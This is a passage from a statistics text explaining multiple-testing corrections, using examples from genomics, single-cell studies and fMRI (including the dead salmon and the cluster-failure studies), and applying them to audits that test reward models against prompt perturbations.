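This formula uses one million, although studies can test more than ten million variants. Parents pass on DNA in long stretches, so neighbouring variants are usually inherited together, a pattern called linkage disequilibrium. If ten variants are always inherited together, their tests all give the same result, so the correction should count them as one test.

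Geneticists can measure this overlap with the maximum-statistic method, shuffling the trait among the participants instead of flipping signs. They record the smallest p-value in the genome for each shuffle and find the value $t$ that only 5% of these minima fall below. The effective number of tests is then

$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{0.05}{t}.$$

If $t$ is 5 × 10⁻⁸, the scan has the same false-alarm risk as a million independent tests, however many variants it includes. Dividing 0.05 by ten million instead of one million would require about 15% more participants to keep a 50% chance of detecting a given effect. Populations of African ancestry need a stricter threshold because their neighbouring variants are less correlated, which raises the effective number of independent tests.

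An auditor can use joint sign-flipping to estimate the effective number of independent tests. If the test statistics of all 260 chat cells had pairwise correlations of 0.5 and no cell had a real effect, the grid would behave roughly like 100 independent tests.

### The replication rule

Geneticists came to expect a variant that passed the threshold to show an effect in the same direction in an independent sample. In this second test, they corrected only for the variants carried forward. Replication guards against errors that no significance threshold can catch, such as a laboratory fault that affects every patient sample but none of the controls.

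The 2019 depression study applied this test to 16 leading variants from an earlier genome-wide scan. Three passed the 0.0031 threshold in a separate British sample, where an average of 0.05 would pass by chance. None of the 16 candidate variants passed for the same diagnosis. The median power for the leading variants was only 14%, and the researchers had calculated that between two and seven of them should replicate. Without that calculation, a reader might have taken the 13 that didn't pass for false alarms.

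Replication samples are often too small because of the winner's curse, the tendency of results selected for significance to be overestimates. Suppose a variant's true effect is four standard errors. It reaches genome-wide significance only if chance lifts the estimate above 5.45 standard errors, and estimates that pass this threshold average 5.9. A researcher who planned the replication from that average would recruit fewer than half the people needed. Huang, Ritchie and colleagues (2018) found that such overestimates were common at low and moderate power, and used resampling to reduce them (*Power, false discovery rate and Winner's Curse in eQTL studies*).

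### Why gene-expression studies accepted some false alarms

Most studies of gene expression, which measure how active each gene is, control the FDR instead of the FWER. Peterson, Bogomolov and colleagues (2015), in *Many phenotypes without many false discoveries*, explain that FWER control suits a search for one or two locations in the genome behind a single disease, especially when following up a finding takes years. By contrast, researchers who test tens of thousands of genes expect many real effects, and a few false leads do little harm if they are a small share of the list.

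How much this gains depends on how many effects there are to find. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2005), in *Power and type I error rate of false discovery rate approaches*, simulated genome scans for a trait and found that FDR control had only slightly more power than Bonferroni. Gene expression is different. Peterson, Service and colleagues (2016), in *Characterization of Expression Quantitative Trait Loci in Pedigrees*, measured it with 34,030 probes in 786 members of large families from Colombia and Costa Rica, and tested whether each probe's readings were heritable. Their counts resemble those of the chat grid:

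| | Heritability of gene expression | Reward-model chat grid |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 34,030 | 260 |
| p-value below 0.05 | 12,631 | 120 |
| Significant after Benjamini-Hochberg | 10,630 | 101 |
| Significant after Bonferroni | 4,496 | 52 |

Benjamini-Hochberg keeps 84% of the uncorrected findings in both the gene data and the chat grid, while Bonferroni keeps 36% and 43%, respectively. In this respect, a published reward-model audit is closer to a gene-expression study than to a genome scan for disease.

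### Checking the p-values against one another

All these corrections assume that the p-values are correct. In 2004, the statistician Bradley Efron pointed out that researchers running thousands of tests can check this assumption. They convert each p-value to a z-score, which follows a standard normal distribution if the test is valid and there is no real effect. If at least nine genes in ten have no effect, nearly all the values in the middle of a histogram of the z-scores come from those genes, so the middle shows how the test behaves when there is no effect.

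Efron fits a normal curve to the middle of the histogram, with mean $\delta_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$, and calls it the empirical null. Each result is then compared with this curve instead of the theoretical one:

$$z' = \frac{z - \delta_0}{\sigma_0}.$$

Suppose the curve is centred at zero but has a standard deviation of 1.5. A z-score of 3 has a theoretical two-sided p-value of 0.0027, but $z'$ is 2 and the corrected p-value is 0.046. Among 10,000 genes without an effect, about 455 would have a z-score beyond 3 in either direction, instead of the 27 expected from the theoretical p-value. A multiple-testing correction applied to the theoretical p-values would wrongly count many of them as discoveries.

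A histogram can be too wide because samples that the test treats as independent are related, because two groups differ in age or day of processing, or because thousands of genes have small real effects. The method cannot distinguish these causes. Genome scans have the same problem with a simpler check, which divides the median squared z-score by its expected value of 0.455. Researchers used to take a ratio well above one as a sign of a faulty analysis, but a trait that depends on thousands of variants can produce such a ratio even when the analysis is sound.

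### Many biological cells, few animals

Single-cell sequencing measures gene activity in each of thousands of biological cells, which often come from just a few animals or patients. Cells from the same animal or patient resemble each other, so they are not independent. Treating them as independent in a statistical test is called pseudoreplication. An auditor makes the same error by counting nine comparisons from one prompt as nine prompts.

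*Confronting false discoveries in single-cell differential expression* (Squair, Gautier and colleagues, 2021) compared 14 methods on 18 datasets that had conventional measurements of the same kind of cells as a reference. The six methods that agreed best with the reference all added up the measurements from each animal's or patient's cells before testing. They lost this advantage when the researchers applied them to individual cells or to random groups of cells.

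Researchers divided untreated samples at random into two groups, so any difference between the groups was a false alarm. Methods that compared individual cells identified hundreds of genes as differing. In simulations, adding animals reduced the number of false alarms, while adding cells increased it.

Sampling more cells per animal makes that animal's average more precise but gives no information about how animals differ. Suppose any two cells from one animal have a correlation of 0.05. With 500 cells per animal, the variance of the mean is 1 + 499 × 0.05, or about 26 times what a test that treats cells as independent assumes, and the false-alarm rate at the 0.05 significance level is 70%. With 5,000 cells per animal, it is 90%.

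Squair and colleagues also checked some findings in the laboratory, using mice with spinal cord injuries. They chose 19 genes that only one of two methods had flagged. The experiments confirmed five of the six genes flagged by the method that accounted for variation between animals, and three of the 13 flagged by the most widely used cell-level test. The sample is small, but the result agrees with the other experiments.

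The error can change a study's main conclusion. *Avoiding false discoveries in single-cell RNA-seq* reanalysed the first single-cell dataset on Alzheimer's disease. The original analysis had found most of the affected genes in neurons, which were the most numerous cells, and only 3% in microglia, the brain's immune cells. When the reanalysis combined each patient's cells, 96% of the affected genes were in microglia.

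Multiple-testing corrections offer little protection because the p-values are so extreme. *Perspectives on rigor and reproducibility in single cell genomics* reports that comparisons of half a dozen samples often give p-values around 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Six samples can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so a permutation test on the samples cannot give a p-value below 0.05. As a similar quick check, an auditor can calculate the smallest p-value that sign-flipping allows for the number of independent prompts. If the reported p-value is far smaller, that is a reason to examine the test before applying a multiple-testing correction.

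For a claim about reward models in general, such as "translation harms reward models," the independent unit is the model. The sample size is therefore at most 26, however many prompts are used, and it is effectively smaller if models built on the same base model behave alike.

### Long lists that are entirely false

Valid p-values can still mislead when features are correlated. Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations*, applied Benjamini-Hochberg to hundreds of thousands of datasets with no real effects, some simulated and some made by shuffling the labels of real data. In the simulated data and the shuffled DNA-methylation data, the method controlled the false discovery rate as intended at the 5% level, reporting no significant features in more than 95% of the datasets. In the remainder,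 it sometimes falsely declared as many as 20% of the features significant.

The bursts were worse in a dataset of about 65 metabolites, small molecules that the body produces and that are strongly correlated with one another. Around 96% of the shuffled versions gave no findings, but the worst gave false findings for about 85% of the metabolites.

Suppose ten cells without a real effect are exact copies of one another, and all have a p-value of 0.04. Bonferroni compares each p-value with 0.005 and flags none of the cells, while Benjamini-Hochberg compares the tenth-ranked p-value with 0.05 and flags all ten. Over repeated audits, Benjamini-Hochberg would raise all ten false alarms 5% of the time, and Bonferroni would do so 0.5% of the time. Both methods stay within their 5% limits, but a reader who sees ten findings will assume some of them must be real.

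Kanduri and colleagues found that Bonferroni and similar methods produced the fewest false findings in their comparison but also had the least power. The Benjamini-Yekutieli version produced fewer and smaller bursts of false findings than Benjamini-Hochberg, and they recommend it as a compromise for users who can accept some loss of power. They also consider Benjamini-Hochberg acceptable for users who understand that a long list of findings is not in itself evidence of a real effect.

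Their other recommendation does not reduce power. The analyst shuffles the labels to create negative-control data, reruns the whole analysis, and counts the findings, repeating this many times. In a reward-model audit, the equivalent is to flip the signs of whole prompts, apply Benjamini-Hochberg to each flipped grid, and count the significant cells. If every pair of the 260 test statistics had a correlation of 0.5 and no cell had a real effect, about one audit in 250 would find 100 or more significant cells. The 101 findings in the chat grid are therefore unlikely to be a single burst of correlated false alarms, although that many false alarms would be practically impossible if the tests were independent.

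### Genes first, variants second

Some studies look for variants that change how active a gene is. They test each gene against thousands of nearby variants, so they need to say both which genes are affected and which variants are responsible. Huang and colleagues describe the usual procedure:

1. For each gene, shuffle the expression values among the participants, test all nearby variants and keep the smallest p-value. Repeat this many times. The share of shuffles with a smaller minimum than the real data is the gene's p-value.
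2. Apply an FDR method to these p-values, with one per gene.
3. For each significant gene, list the variants that pass a threshold derived from the second step.

The shuffling accounts for linkage disequilibrium, because a gene surrounded by many copies of the same variant gets no extra chances to look significant.

A single correction over all gene-variant pairs does not control the error rate for genes. Suppose ten genes are truly affected, and each has 95 linked variants that all show the effect. That gives 950 correct pairs, and a 5% FDR allows about 50 false ones. If these fall in 50 different unaffected genes, 50 of the 60 genes reported are wrong, even though only 5% of the pairs are. Huang and colleagues simulated the 618 genes of one chromosome, with 200 truly affected. Correcting over all pairs left the FDR for genes well above its target, and only the two-step procedures controlled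 it.

The GTEx project measured gene expression in 44 tissues from 449 donors, so it had to account for testing across tissues as well. *Genetic effects on gene expression across human tissues* (2017) reports affected genes for each tissue at a 5% FDR, for a total of 19,725 different genes. The share of false alarms among these genes can exceed 5%, because real effects tend to recur across tissues while false alarms are scattered. The tissue lists had 152,869 entries combined, of which about 7,600 would be false at a 5% rate. If each of those were in a different gene with no real effect, more than a third of the 19,725 genes would be false alarms.

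A hierarchical method that controlled the FDR for genes across all tissues identified 17,411 genes, 2,314 fewer. It also found more genes in the tissues with the fewest donors, and the average number of tissues per gene rose from 7.8 to 8.3. Once a gene has passed based on the combined evidence from all its tissues, a weaker result in one of them can count.

The order of testing depends on which discovery is more interesting. In the family study, Peterson and colleagues tested variants first and genes second. They reasoned that almost every gene probably has a nearby variant that affects it, but few variants affect any gene, so finding one that does is more interesting. They also tested nearby and distant variants separately, because nearby effects are much more common. At a 5% FDR for variants, they found 139,668 with nearby effects and 11,016 with distant ones.

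Testing variants first changes which findings are reported more than how many. In 2015, Peterson and colleagues reanalysed 23 flowering traits of thale cress, a small plant, using 216,130 variants. A single correction across all variant-trait pairs selected 139 variants and 161 pairs. The hierarchical method, which tests variants first, selected 131 variants but 174 pairs. It dropped eight variants that the single correction had each linked to only one trait, and it linked others to more traits.

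Nearby effects replicated more often than distant ones, even though the error limits were similar. Of the genes in the family study that had nearby effects and also appeared in other studies' data, 74% were significant in at least one of those studies, compared with 15% for distant effects. In a British study of twins, between 84% and 94% of GTEx's nearby effects replicated, but only three of the 560 testable distant effects did. Low power explains part of this gap, since distant effects are harder to detect, but some of the distant findings may also be false. An auditor who finds a similar gap between two groups of perturbations should report the groups separately.

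### Which lessons carry over to a grid of reward models

Reward-model auditors cannot reuse the genome-wide threshold. Geneticists can share one threshold because everyone who studies a population scans the same genome, with the same correlations between variants. Reward-model audits have no standard set of perturbations, and the correlations change with the models and prompts, so auditors have to calculate the effective number of tests for each audit.

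The case for extreme strictness is also weaker. A genome scan runs many tests to find a few real effects. The published chat grid has fewer tests, and many of them reflect real effects, so even an uncorrected list would contain few false alarms. However, this is only true on average across the grid. Emphasis marks significantly lowered the confidence of only two of the 26 models, so the emphasis column is more like a genome scan than the translation column is.

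Efron's empirical null fails for the same reason. It works only when a large majority of tests have no real effect, but 120 of the 260 chat cells have a t-statistic above 1.66. The middle of the histogram is well above zero, so fitting the null curve there would count a typical weakness as normal behaviour. Auditors can use the unperturbed control cell instead.

Auditors can use replication almost exactly as geneticists do, and it is easier for them because they don't have to recruit thousands of new participants. Zang and colleagues' repeat of the chat audit on RewardBench prompts is already an informal replication. To make it formal, an auditor would fix the list of cells, the direction of each effect and the threshold beforehand, then calculate how many cells should replicate given the power of the second test. The calculation should use effect sizes reduced to correct for the winner's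 curse.

Auditors can also count separate causes instead of significant results, as geneticists do. In the family study, heritable probes with any associated variant had a median of 23 such variants, but a median of two were enough to account for the associations, because most of the others were nearby variants reflecting the same signal. Translation and translation with restructuring may likewise be one weakness listed twice. The auditor can check by subtracting each prompt's fall under translation alone from its fall under the combined change, then testing whether the average difference is above zero. If it is not, the auditor has no evidence that restructuring adds a separate weakness.

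## How brain imaging dealt with correlated tests

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which rises where brain cells become more active. The scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels and takes a new image every two or three seconds. Researchers then test each voxel for a difference between conditions such as performing a task and resting. Voxels three millimetres wide give roughly 50,000 tests, according to *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging*, and finer scans can exceed 200,000. The signal spreads across neighbouring voxels, and researchers also blur the images to reduce noise, so the tests are strongly correlated.

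Early studies often declared a voxel active if its uncorrected p-value was below 0.001. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* points out that with 100,000 tests, this threshold can produce about 100 false alarms.

### The dead salmon

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, showed the problem by scanning a dead fish. They showed the fish photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge what each person felt. Their later paper of the same title describes 12 blocks of four photographs, each followed by 12 seconds of rest, and 140 scans of the whole brain. They compared the signal during photographs and rest, and counted voxels with a p-value below 0.001 in groups of at least three.

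Bennett and colleagues searched 8,064 voxels and found 16 that were significant before correction for multiple tests. One cluster of 81 cubic millimetres was in the salmon's brain cavity, and a smaller one was in its spinal column. When the researchers controlled the FDR or the FWER, no voxel remained significant, even with the limit at 25%.

About eight of 8,064 voxels would have p-values below 0.001 by chance alone. Finding 16 is not very surprising, because false alarms tend to occur together in neighbouring voxels. The analysis also did not adjust for the correlation between successive scans, which can make p-values too low, so the number of tests may not explain all 16.

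The experiment shows that an uncorrected analysis can find activity where there is none, but one scan cannot show how often this happens or which published findings are wrong. Live Science's *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People* reported that some bloggers concluded the fish was still thinking. Bennett said he wanted to persuade the minority of researchers who reported uncorrected results to start correcting them.

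A large minority of fMRI studies did not correct for multiple tests. Bennett and colleagues checked fMRI studies published in five journals in 2008 and found that between 60% and 75% used a correction. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* cites a review in which 41% of 241 studies from 2007 to 2012 reported no formal correction.

### From smoothness to a threshold

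Bonferroni's method ignores the correlation between voxels, whereas random field theory accounts for it by estimating how smooth the map of test statistics is. Researchers express smoothness as the width, at half its maximum height, of the blur that would produce the observed correlation between neighbouring voxels. A block of that width in every direction is called a resolution element, or resel.

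Suppose a brain has 200,000 voxels, each two millimetres wide, and the smoothness is ten millimetres. A resel then contains 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 voxels, and the brain contains $R = 1{,}600$ resels. If there is no real effect, the expected number of separate regions above a high threshold $z$ is approximately

$$R\,\frac{(4\ln 2)^{3/2}}{(2\pi)^2}\,(z^2-1)\,e^{-z^2/2}.$$

The probability of at least one such region cannot exceed the expected number, so setting the formula equal to 0.05 limits the FWER to about 5%. The resulting threshold is $z = 4.75$, which corresponds to a p-value of one in a million. Bonferroni's threshold would be one in four million. The 200,000 correlated tests therefore need about the same correction as 50,000 independent ones.

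Few weak effects exceed such a high threshold, so many researchers test clusters of voxels instead:

1. Choose a cluster-defining threshold, such as p = 0.001, and keep the voxels that pass it.
2. Join neighbouring voxels into clusters.
3. Find the size that the largest cluster would exceed by chance in only 5% of maps without a real effect.
4. Declare every cluster above that size significant.

This is the maximum-statistic method with cluster size as the statistic. Researchers can find the size limit by permutation or calculate it from random field theory. Unlike the voxel threshold, the calculated size limit requires the correlation between voxels to fall with distance along a bell-shaped curve and the smoothness to be the same throughout the brain.

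### Millions of analyses with no real effect

Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2015), in *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*, tested these methods on real scans of healthy people lying at rest. They invented a schedule of tasks and analysed the scans as if the people had followed it. Because nobody had performed the tasks and the groups were drawn at random, any significant activity or difference between groups was a false alarm. For each combination of settings, they ran 1,000 random analyses and counted how many had at least one false alarm.

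The first version covered 396 people and 1.92 million analyses with the three most common software packages. The published version, *Cluster failure* (2016), covered 499 people and about three million analyses. The error rate should have been 5% for every method except the informal rule in the fourth row, which has no stated rate.

| Method | Analyses with a false alarm |
|---|---|
| Single voxels, random field theory | Often below 5% |
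| Clusters defined at p = 0.001, formula or simulation | Almost always above 5%, sometimes only slightly |
| Clusters defined at p = 0.01, formula or simulation | Often 50% or more, up to 70% |
| Any cluster of at least 80 cubic millimetres at p = 0.001 | 50 to 90% with most software |
| Permutation, comparing two groups | About 5% |

The salmon's larger cluster, at 81 cubic millimetres, would have passed the informal rule.

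The main cause was the assumption that the correlation between voxels falls with distance along a bell-shaped curve. In real scans, distant voxels are more strongly correlated than that, so large clusters form by chance more often than the theory predicts. A loose cluster-defining threshold makes this worse because it produces larger clusters, which depend more on the long-distance correlations. The theory also assumes uniform smoothness, but smoothness varied across the brain, and false clusters appeared most often where it was high. One software package also had a 15-year-old programming error that made its cluster-size limits too low. Permutation tests assume neither the bell-shaped curve nor uniform smoothness, because they take the correlations from the data.

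The choice of correction method could reverse a conclusion in ordinary task data. In a study of word and object processing, one cluster had a corrected p-value of 0.018 under random field theory and 0.25 under permutation testing.

A stricter significance level would not have solved the problem. In the follow-up *Cluster failure revisited*, Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018) lowered the nominal error rate from 5% to 1% in 18,000 analyses. This should have removed 80% of the false alarms but removed only 31%. Errors in the assumed distribution matter most in its extreme tail, which every correction for many tests relies on.

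Flandin and Friston (2017), defending the theory in *Analysis of family-wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, replied that cluster tests fail only when the cluster-defining threshold is loose, as the theory predicts. The two sides agree about single voxels and the threshold of 0.01. At 0.001, Eklund and colleagues still found a small excess of false positives in most settings. Guidance from Stanford advises against using a cluster-defining threshold looser than 0.001 with these methods.

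The published paper also overstated its consequences by saying that the results called some 40,000 studies into question, when 40,000 was an estimate of the entire fMRI literature. In *Errata for Cluster failure* (NISOx blog, 2016), Nichols regretted the number and estimated that about 15,000 papers had used corrected cluster tests, some 3,500 of them with the worst setting, and that another 13,000 had used no correction. The journal at first declined to publish a correction, then agreed. In 2018, Eklund and colleagues revised the estimate for the worst setting to about 2,500 of 23,000 studies. They advised readers to be most sceptical of uncorrected findings and of clusters that barely reach significance, since large clusters with very low p-values could remain significant in a better analysis.

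### When sign-flipping detects the wrong thing

Permutation worked in every two-group comparison that Eklund and colleagues ran, but in only 60% of their single-group settings. The single-group version is a sign-flip test, like the one in Reward Auditor.

They first suspected skewed data, which would violate the test's symmetry assumption. In the follow-up, they tried reducing the skew, limiting the influence of outliers and replacing sign flips with the bootstrap, but none of these worked for every dataset. Maps of the false alarms then pointed to a large vein along the top of the brain. At one site, the vein's signal followed the invented schedule in many people, so the sign-flip test detected a consistent effect unrelated to brain activity. In a comparison of two groups, the vein's effect cancelled out because it was present in both.

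Cleaning such artefacts out of the scans and testing in both directions brought the false-alarm rate to about 5% at two sites. At the third, the researchers also had to retrain the cleaning software to recognise that site's artefacts.

A reward-model audit can fail in the same way if the scoring software cuts off lengthened responses. The sign-flip test would correctly detect a fall in confidence, but the auditor would blame the reward model for a software fault. Adding more prompts would make the p-value smaller without correcting this mistake.

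### Real effects lost to strict correction

Lieberman and Cunningham argued in 2009 that imaging researchers worried too much about false alarms. They said strict correction favours large effects in vision and movement over subtler ones in thought and emotion. They also argued that false alarms disappear when other researchers fail to replicate them, while a missed effect may never be studied again. They recommended an uncorrected threshold of 0.005 with a minimum cluster of ten voxels.

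The concern about missed effects is sound, but the proposed rule offers little protection against false alarms. Bennett and colleagues cite simulations in which the rule produced significant clusters from pure noise almost every time. Replication can also take a long time to remove a false alarm, as it did with the candidate genes for depression.

In *Improving power in functional magnetic resonance imaging by moving beyond cluster-level inference*, Noble, Mejia and colleagues (2022) measured how many real effects strict correction misses. They used scans of 1,000 people to establish which connections between brain regions differ between rest and seven tasks. They then repeatedly drew samples of 40, 80 or 120 people and checked how many of these differences each method detected.

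With 40 people, FWER control over single connections detected the average effect only 10% of the time. For effects of half a standard deviation, the detection rate was 3% under FWER control and 80% under FDR control. Testing whole networks of connections also increased power. At that effect size, FDR control over networks had about the same power with 40 people as FWER control had with 80.

FDR control had such a large advantage because most connections showed real effects. In the full sample, 87% differed significantly between task and rest, so the Benjamini-Hochberg threshold could rise close to 0.05. FWER control still had to limit the chance of even one false alarm among nearly 36,000 connections.

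Noble and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of detections were false, but they counted a detection as false only if it had the wrong sign, and few connections had no effect. Their results are therefore a better guide to the translation column of the chat grid than to the emphasis column, where real effects are rare.

### What a significant cluster locates

Cluster tests have more power but locate activity less precisely. The null hypothesis for a cluster is that none of its voxels is active, so a significant result shows only that at least one is. A large cluster therefore supports a vaguer claim about location than a small one, although it looks more impressive on a map. Researchers call this the spatial specificity paradox.

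In 2018, Rosenblatt and colleagues introduced all-resolutions inference, which uses closed testing to calculate a lower bound on the share of active voxels in any region. The researcher can pick the region after seeing the map, for example by choosing part of a large cluster.

In *Cluster extent inference revisited*, Goeman, Górecki and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to tests of cluster size. They applied it to scans of 80 people doing a memory task. Each scan had 257,659 voxels. A permutation test set the size limit at 72 voxels, and six clusters exceeded it.

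| Cluster | Voxels | Share active, at least |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8,870 | 37% |
| B | 8,526 | 40% |
| C | 7,956 | 33% |
| D | 6,652 | 37% |
| E | 350 | 19% |
| F | 100 | 10% |

The bounds let a researcher claim at least 3,200 active voxels among the 8,870 in cluster A, rather than only one. The method also gives bounds for anatomical regions that a cluster only partly covers. Cluster C extends beyond the cerebellum, so its significance alone does not show that the cerebellum is active, but the method puts the active share of the cerebellum at 5.8% or more. These bounds require no extra correction, and every cluster that is significant in the ordinary test gets a bound above zero.

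A group of perturbations is like a cluster, so a developer learns less from a significant result for the whole group than from the earlier bound for the Llama model, which was at least three of the five response perturbations.

### Seventy analyses of one dataset

Correcting for multiple tests is only one of many choices in an analysis. For *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people making risky decisions. Each team used its own methods to answer nine yes-or-no questions about activity in particular brain regions.

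No two teams used the same workflow. The share of teams reporting a significant result was 84% for one question, 6% for three others, and between 21% and 37% for the remaining five. On average, a fifth of the teams disagreed with the majority. Many teams' maps were similar before they applied a threshold, so part of the disagreement arose at the final step. It is unclear from the dataset which teams were right, but two teams that both controlled their error rate at 5% could still reach opposite conclusions.

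*Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* later combined the maps from 55 of the 70 teams, treating every workflow as equally correct. Germani, Fromont and colleagues (2025), in *HCP Multi-Pipeline*, ran 24 typical workflows on scans of 1,080 people and published the results so that others can study which workflow choices affect the results.

Auditors make similar choices about which chat template to use, whether to exclude truncated responses, and whether to test scores or confidences. With two options for each, there are eight possible workflows. If an auditor tries all eight at the 0.05 level and reports the most striking result, each robust cell has up to a 40% chance of a false alarm. The auditor should choose one workflow in advance, run the others as a check, and report which weaknesses appear in most of them.

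### Running an audit on data with no effect

The approach of Eklund and colleagues works for any complicated analysis. The researcher runs the whole analysis on data with no real effect and counts the alarms. Noble and colleagues did a similar check by comparing two resting scans of each person after shuffling the labels.

An auditor could do the same with two harmless versions of each prompt:

1. Make both versions with the same kind of change, for example two different sets of random typing errors.
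2. Toss a coin for each prompt to decide which version to label "original" and which "perturbed". Use the same labels for every reward model.
3. Run the full audit on the labelled prompts, including the scoring, the tests and the correction.
4. Record every cell that the audit declares vulnerable.
5. Repeat with new coin tosses and a new random selection of prompts.

When there are no real effects, every declared cell is a false alarm, so the FDR equals the FWER. A 5% limit on either then means that no more than about 5% of the runs should declare anything. The observed share will vary by chance. If the true rate is 5%, the share will usually be between 1% and 9% in 100 independent runs, and between 3.6% and 6.4% in 1,000. These ranges are wider if the runs share many prompts.

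The auditor must toss the coins that assign the labels before scoring. Suppose the software scores originals one at a time and perturbed versions in batches of eight, and the larger batches lower confidence slightly. When the labels are assigned first, the versions labeled "perturbed" get lower confidences, and the fault shows up as false alarms. Assigning the labels after scoring would hide the fault, because it would affect both labels equally. To save computing time, the auditor can instead score both versions once under each setting, then use the coin tosses to select from the stored scores.

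Using one coin toss per prompt also lets the check detect pseudoreplication, where a test wrongly treats correlated comparisons as independent. If each of the nine comparisons from an RM-Bench prompt had its own toss, the tosses would remove the correlation between them, and the faulty test would appear valid.

The location of the false alarms can help identify a fault. At an uncorrected level of 0.05, each cell should produce about 50 false alarms in 1,000 runs. If one reward model has 100 false alarms in every cell, the auditor should check how the software handles that model.

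Random labels cannot reveal every problem, because they make the differences symmetric. An audit could pass the check even if a real perturbation produces differences skewed enough to make the sign-flip test unreliable. The auditor therefore still needs the histogram of the real differences.

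## When scenarios and model versions keep being added

The Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg methods all start from a complete list of p-values. Many audits never have one, because the developer trains a new checkpoint every week or the auditor adds new perturbations after seeing the previous results.

### Why a fixed correction fails

Suppose an auditor tests ten perturbations on each weekly checkpoint, with fresh prompts, and applies a Bonferroni correction at the 5% level to each week's tests. If no checkpoint has a real weakness, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year can reach 1 − 0.95^52, or about 93%.

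Repeating the correction over all tests to date can withdraw findings that people have already acted on. For example, a single p-value of 0.03 is significant under Benjamini-Hochberg at the 0.05 level. If a second test gives a p-value of 0.50, the threshold for the first drops to 0.025 and the finding is no longer significant, but the developer may already have postponed a release because of it.

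The auditor could instead divide the 5% in advance, giving half to the first test, a quarter to the second, and so on. These thresholds never add up to more than 0.05, so the FWER stays within 5% however long the audit runs. But the tenth test would need a p-value below 0.00005.

### Earning and spending an error budget

Dean Foster and Robert Stine proposed a method for this problem in 2008, called alpha-investing. The auditor starts with a budget of, say, 0.05 and chooses a level for each test as it arrives. If a test at level $a$ is not significant, the budget falls by $a/(1-a)$. If it is significant, the budget rises by 0.05. A first test at 0.01 therefore leaves a budget of about 0.04 if the result is not significant and 0.10 if it is. The method keeps the expected number of false alarms at or below 5% of one plus the expected number of significant results.

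LORD, by Adel Javanmard and Andrea Montanari, sets the levels by a fixed rule. In a version from 2017, the threshold for test $t$ is

$$\alpha_t = W_0\,\gamma_t + (\alpha - W_0)\,\gamma_{t-\tau_1} + \alpha\sum_{j\ge2}\gamma_{t-\tau_j},$$

where $W_0$ is the starting budget, $\tau_j$ is the test that produced the $j$-th finding, and the weights $\gamma$ add up to one. Terms for findings that have not yet happened are zero. Each finding releases a new amount, which the rule spreads over later tests.

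The table uses $\alpha = 0.05$, a starting budget of 0.025 for LORD, and weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. It also includes SAFFRON, a later method.

| Week | p-value | LORD threshold | SAFFRON threshold | Declared vulnerable by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.0125 | 0.0063 | Neither |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 | Both |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.0156 | 0.0125 | Neither |
| 4 | 0.015 | 0.0078 | 0.0063 | Neither |
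| 5 | 0.003 | 0.0039 | 0.0063 | Both |
| 6 | 0.015 | 0.0270 | 0.0188 | Both |

LORD's threshold in week 6 is 0.025/64 + 0.025/16 + 0.05/2, or 0.027. A p-value of 0.015 passes that week, although the same value failed in week 4. Benjamini-Hochberg, applied to all six p-values at once, would have declared four cells significant instead of three. LORD finds one fewer because it decides each week without knowing the later p-values.

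The rule works because the sum of the thresholds limits the expected number of false alarms, and that sum is at most 0.05 times the number of findings, or 0.05 if there are none. After six weeks, the LORD thresholds total 0.073 for three findings, well below the 0.15 allowed.

LORD counts every test against its false-alarm budget, as if no cell had a real effect. SAFFRON, which Aaditya Ramdas and colleagues introduced in 2018, counts only tests with a p-value above a cutoff, here 0.5. About half the cells without a real effect have p-values above this cutoff, so SAFFRON counts each of those tests double, which here means starting with half of LORD's budget. Because small p-values use up none of the budget, SAFFRON's threshold was higher than LORD's in week 5, but its main advantage comes in long audits with many weaknesses.

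Both methods control the FDR if the p-values are independent. Checkpoints scored on the same prompts violate this condition.

Easy findings also make later tests less strict. LORD's fourth threshold is 0.042 if the first three checkpoints are obviously broken, but 0.0016 if the first three tests find nothing. Ramdas and colleagues called this piggybacking and proposed versions in which old findings gradually lose their influence.

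### E-values and repeated looks at the data

An auditor may also want to add prompts to a single cell until the result is clear. This makes ordinary p-values invalid. If the auditor runs a two-sided test at the 0.05 level after each of ten equal batches, a cell with no real effect has about a 19% chance of testing significant at least once.

E-values, whose expected value is at most one under the null hypothesis, avoid this problem. One way to construct an e-value is to track a bettor's total in a fair game. The auditor starts with one unit and, for each prompt, bets that confidence will fall. A fall multiplies the total by 1.6 and a rise multiplies it by 0.4. If falls and rises are equally likely, the average multiplier is one.

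Nine falls and one rise give 1.6^9 × 0.4, or 27.5. A player in a fair game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting stake, because otherwise stopping at that point would be profitable on average. The auditor can therefore check the product after every prompt and declare the cell vulnerable as soon as it reaches 20. If the one rise came last, the product would reach 20 after seven prompts.

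This freedom reduces statistical power. The reciprocal of an e-value is a valid p-value, so an e-value of 27.5 corresponds to a p-value of 0.036. The exact test for nine falls out of ten gives a p-value of 0.011.

The auditor can also bet on the size of a fall, multiplying by $1 + b\,d_i$ for a fall of $d_i$ in confidence, with $b$ between zero and one. The product is then a valid e-value whenever the true average fall is zero or less, even if the differences are skewed. In the earlier example with many small falls and rare large rises, the sign-flip test raised a false alarm whenever all 129 prompts showed falls of 0.01. With $b = 1$, the product for those prompts is only 3.6. However, small real effects also take many prompts to detect. With an average fall of 0.02, the product typically needs at least 150 prompts to reach 20.

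For many cells, Ruodu Wang and Ramdas developed the e-BH procedure, which applies the idea of Benjamini-Hochberg to e-values. The auditor sorts the $m$ e-values from largest to smallest, finds the last rank $k$ at which the e-value is at least $m/(\alpha k)$, and declares the first $k$ cells vulnerable. For six cells at 5%:

| Rank | E-value | Required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 120 |
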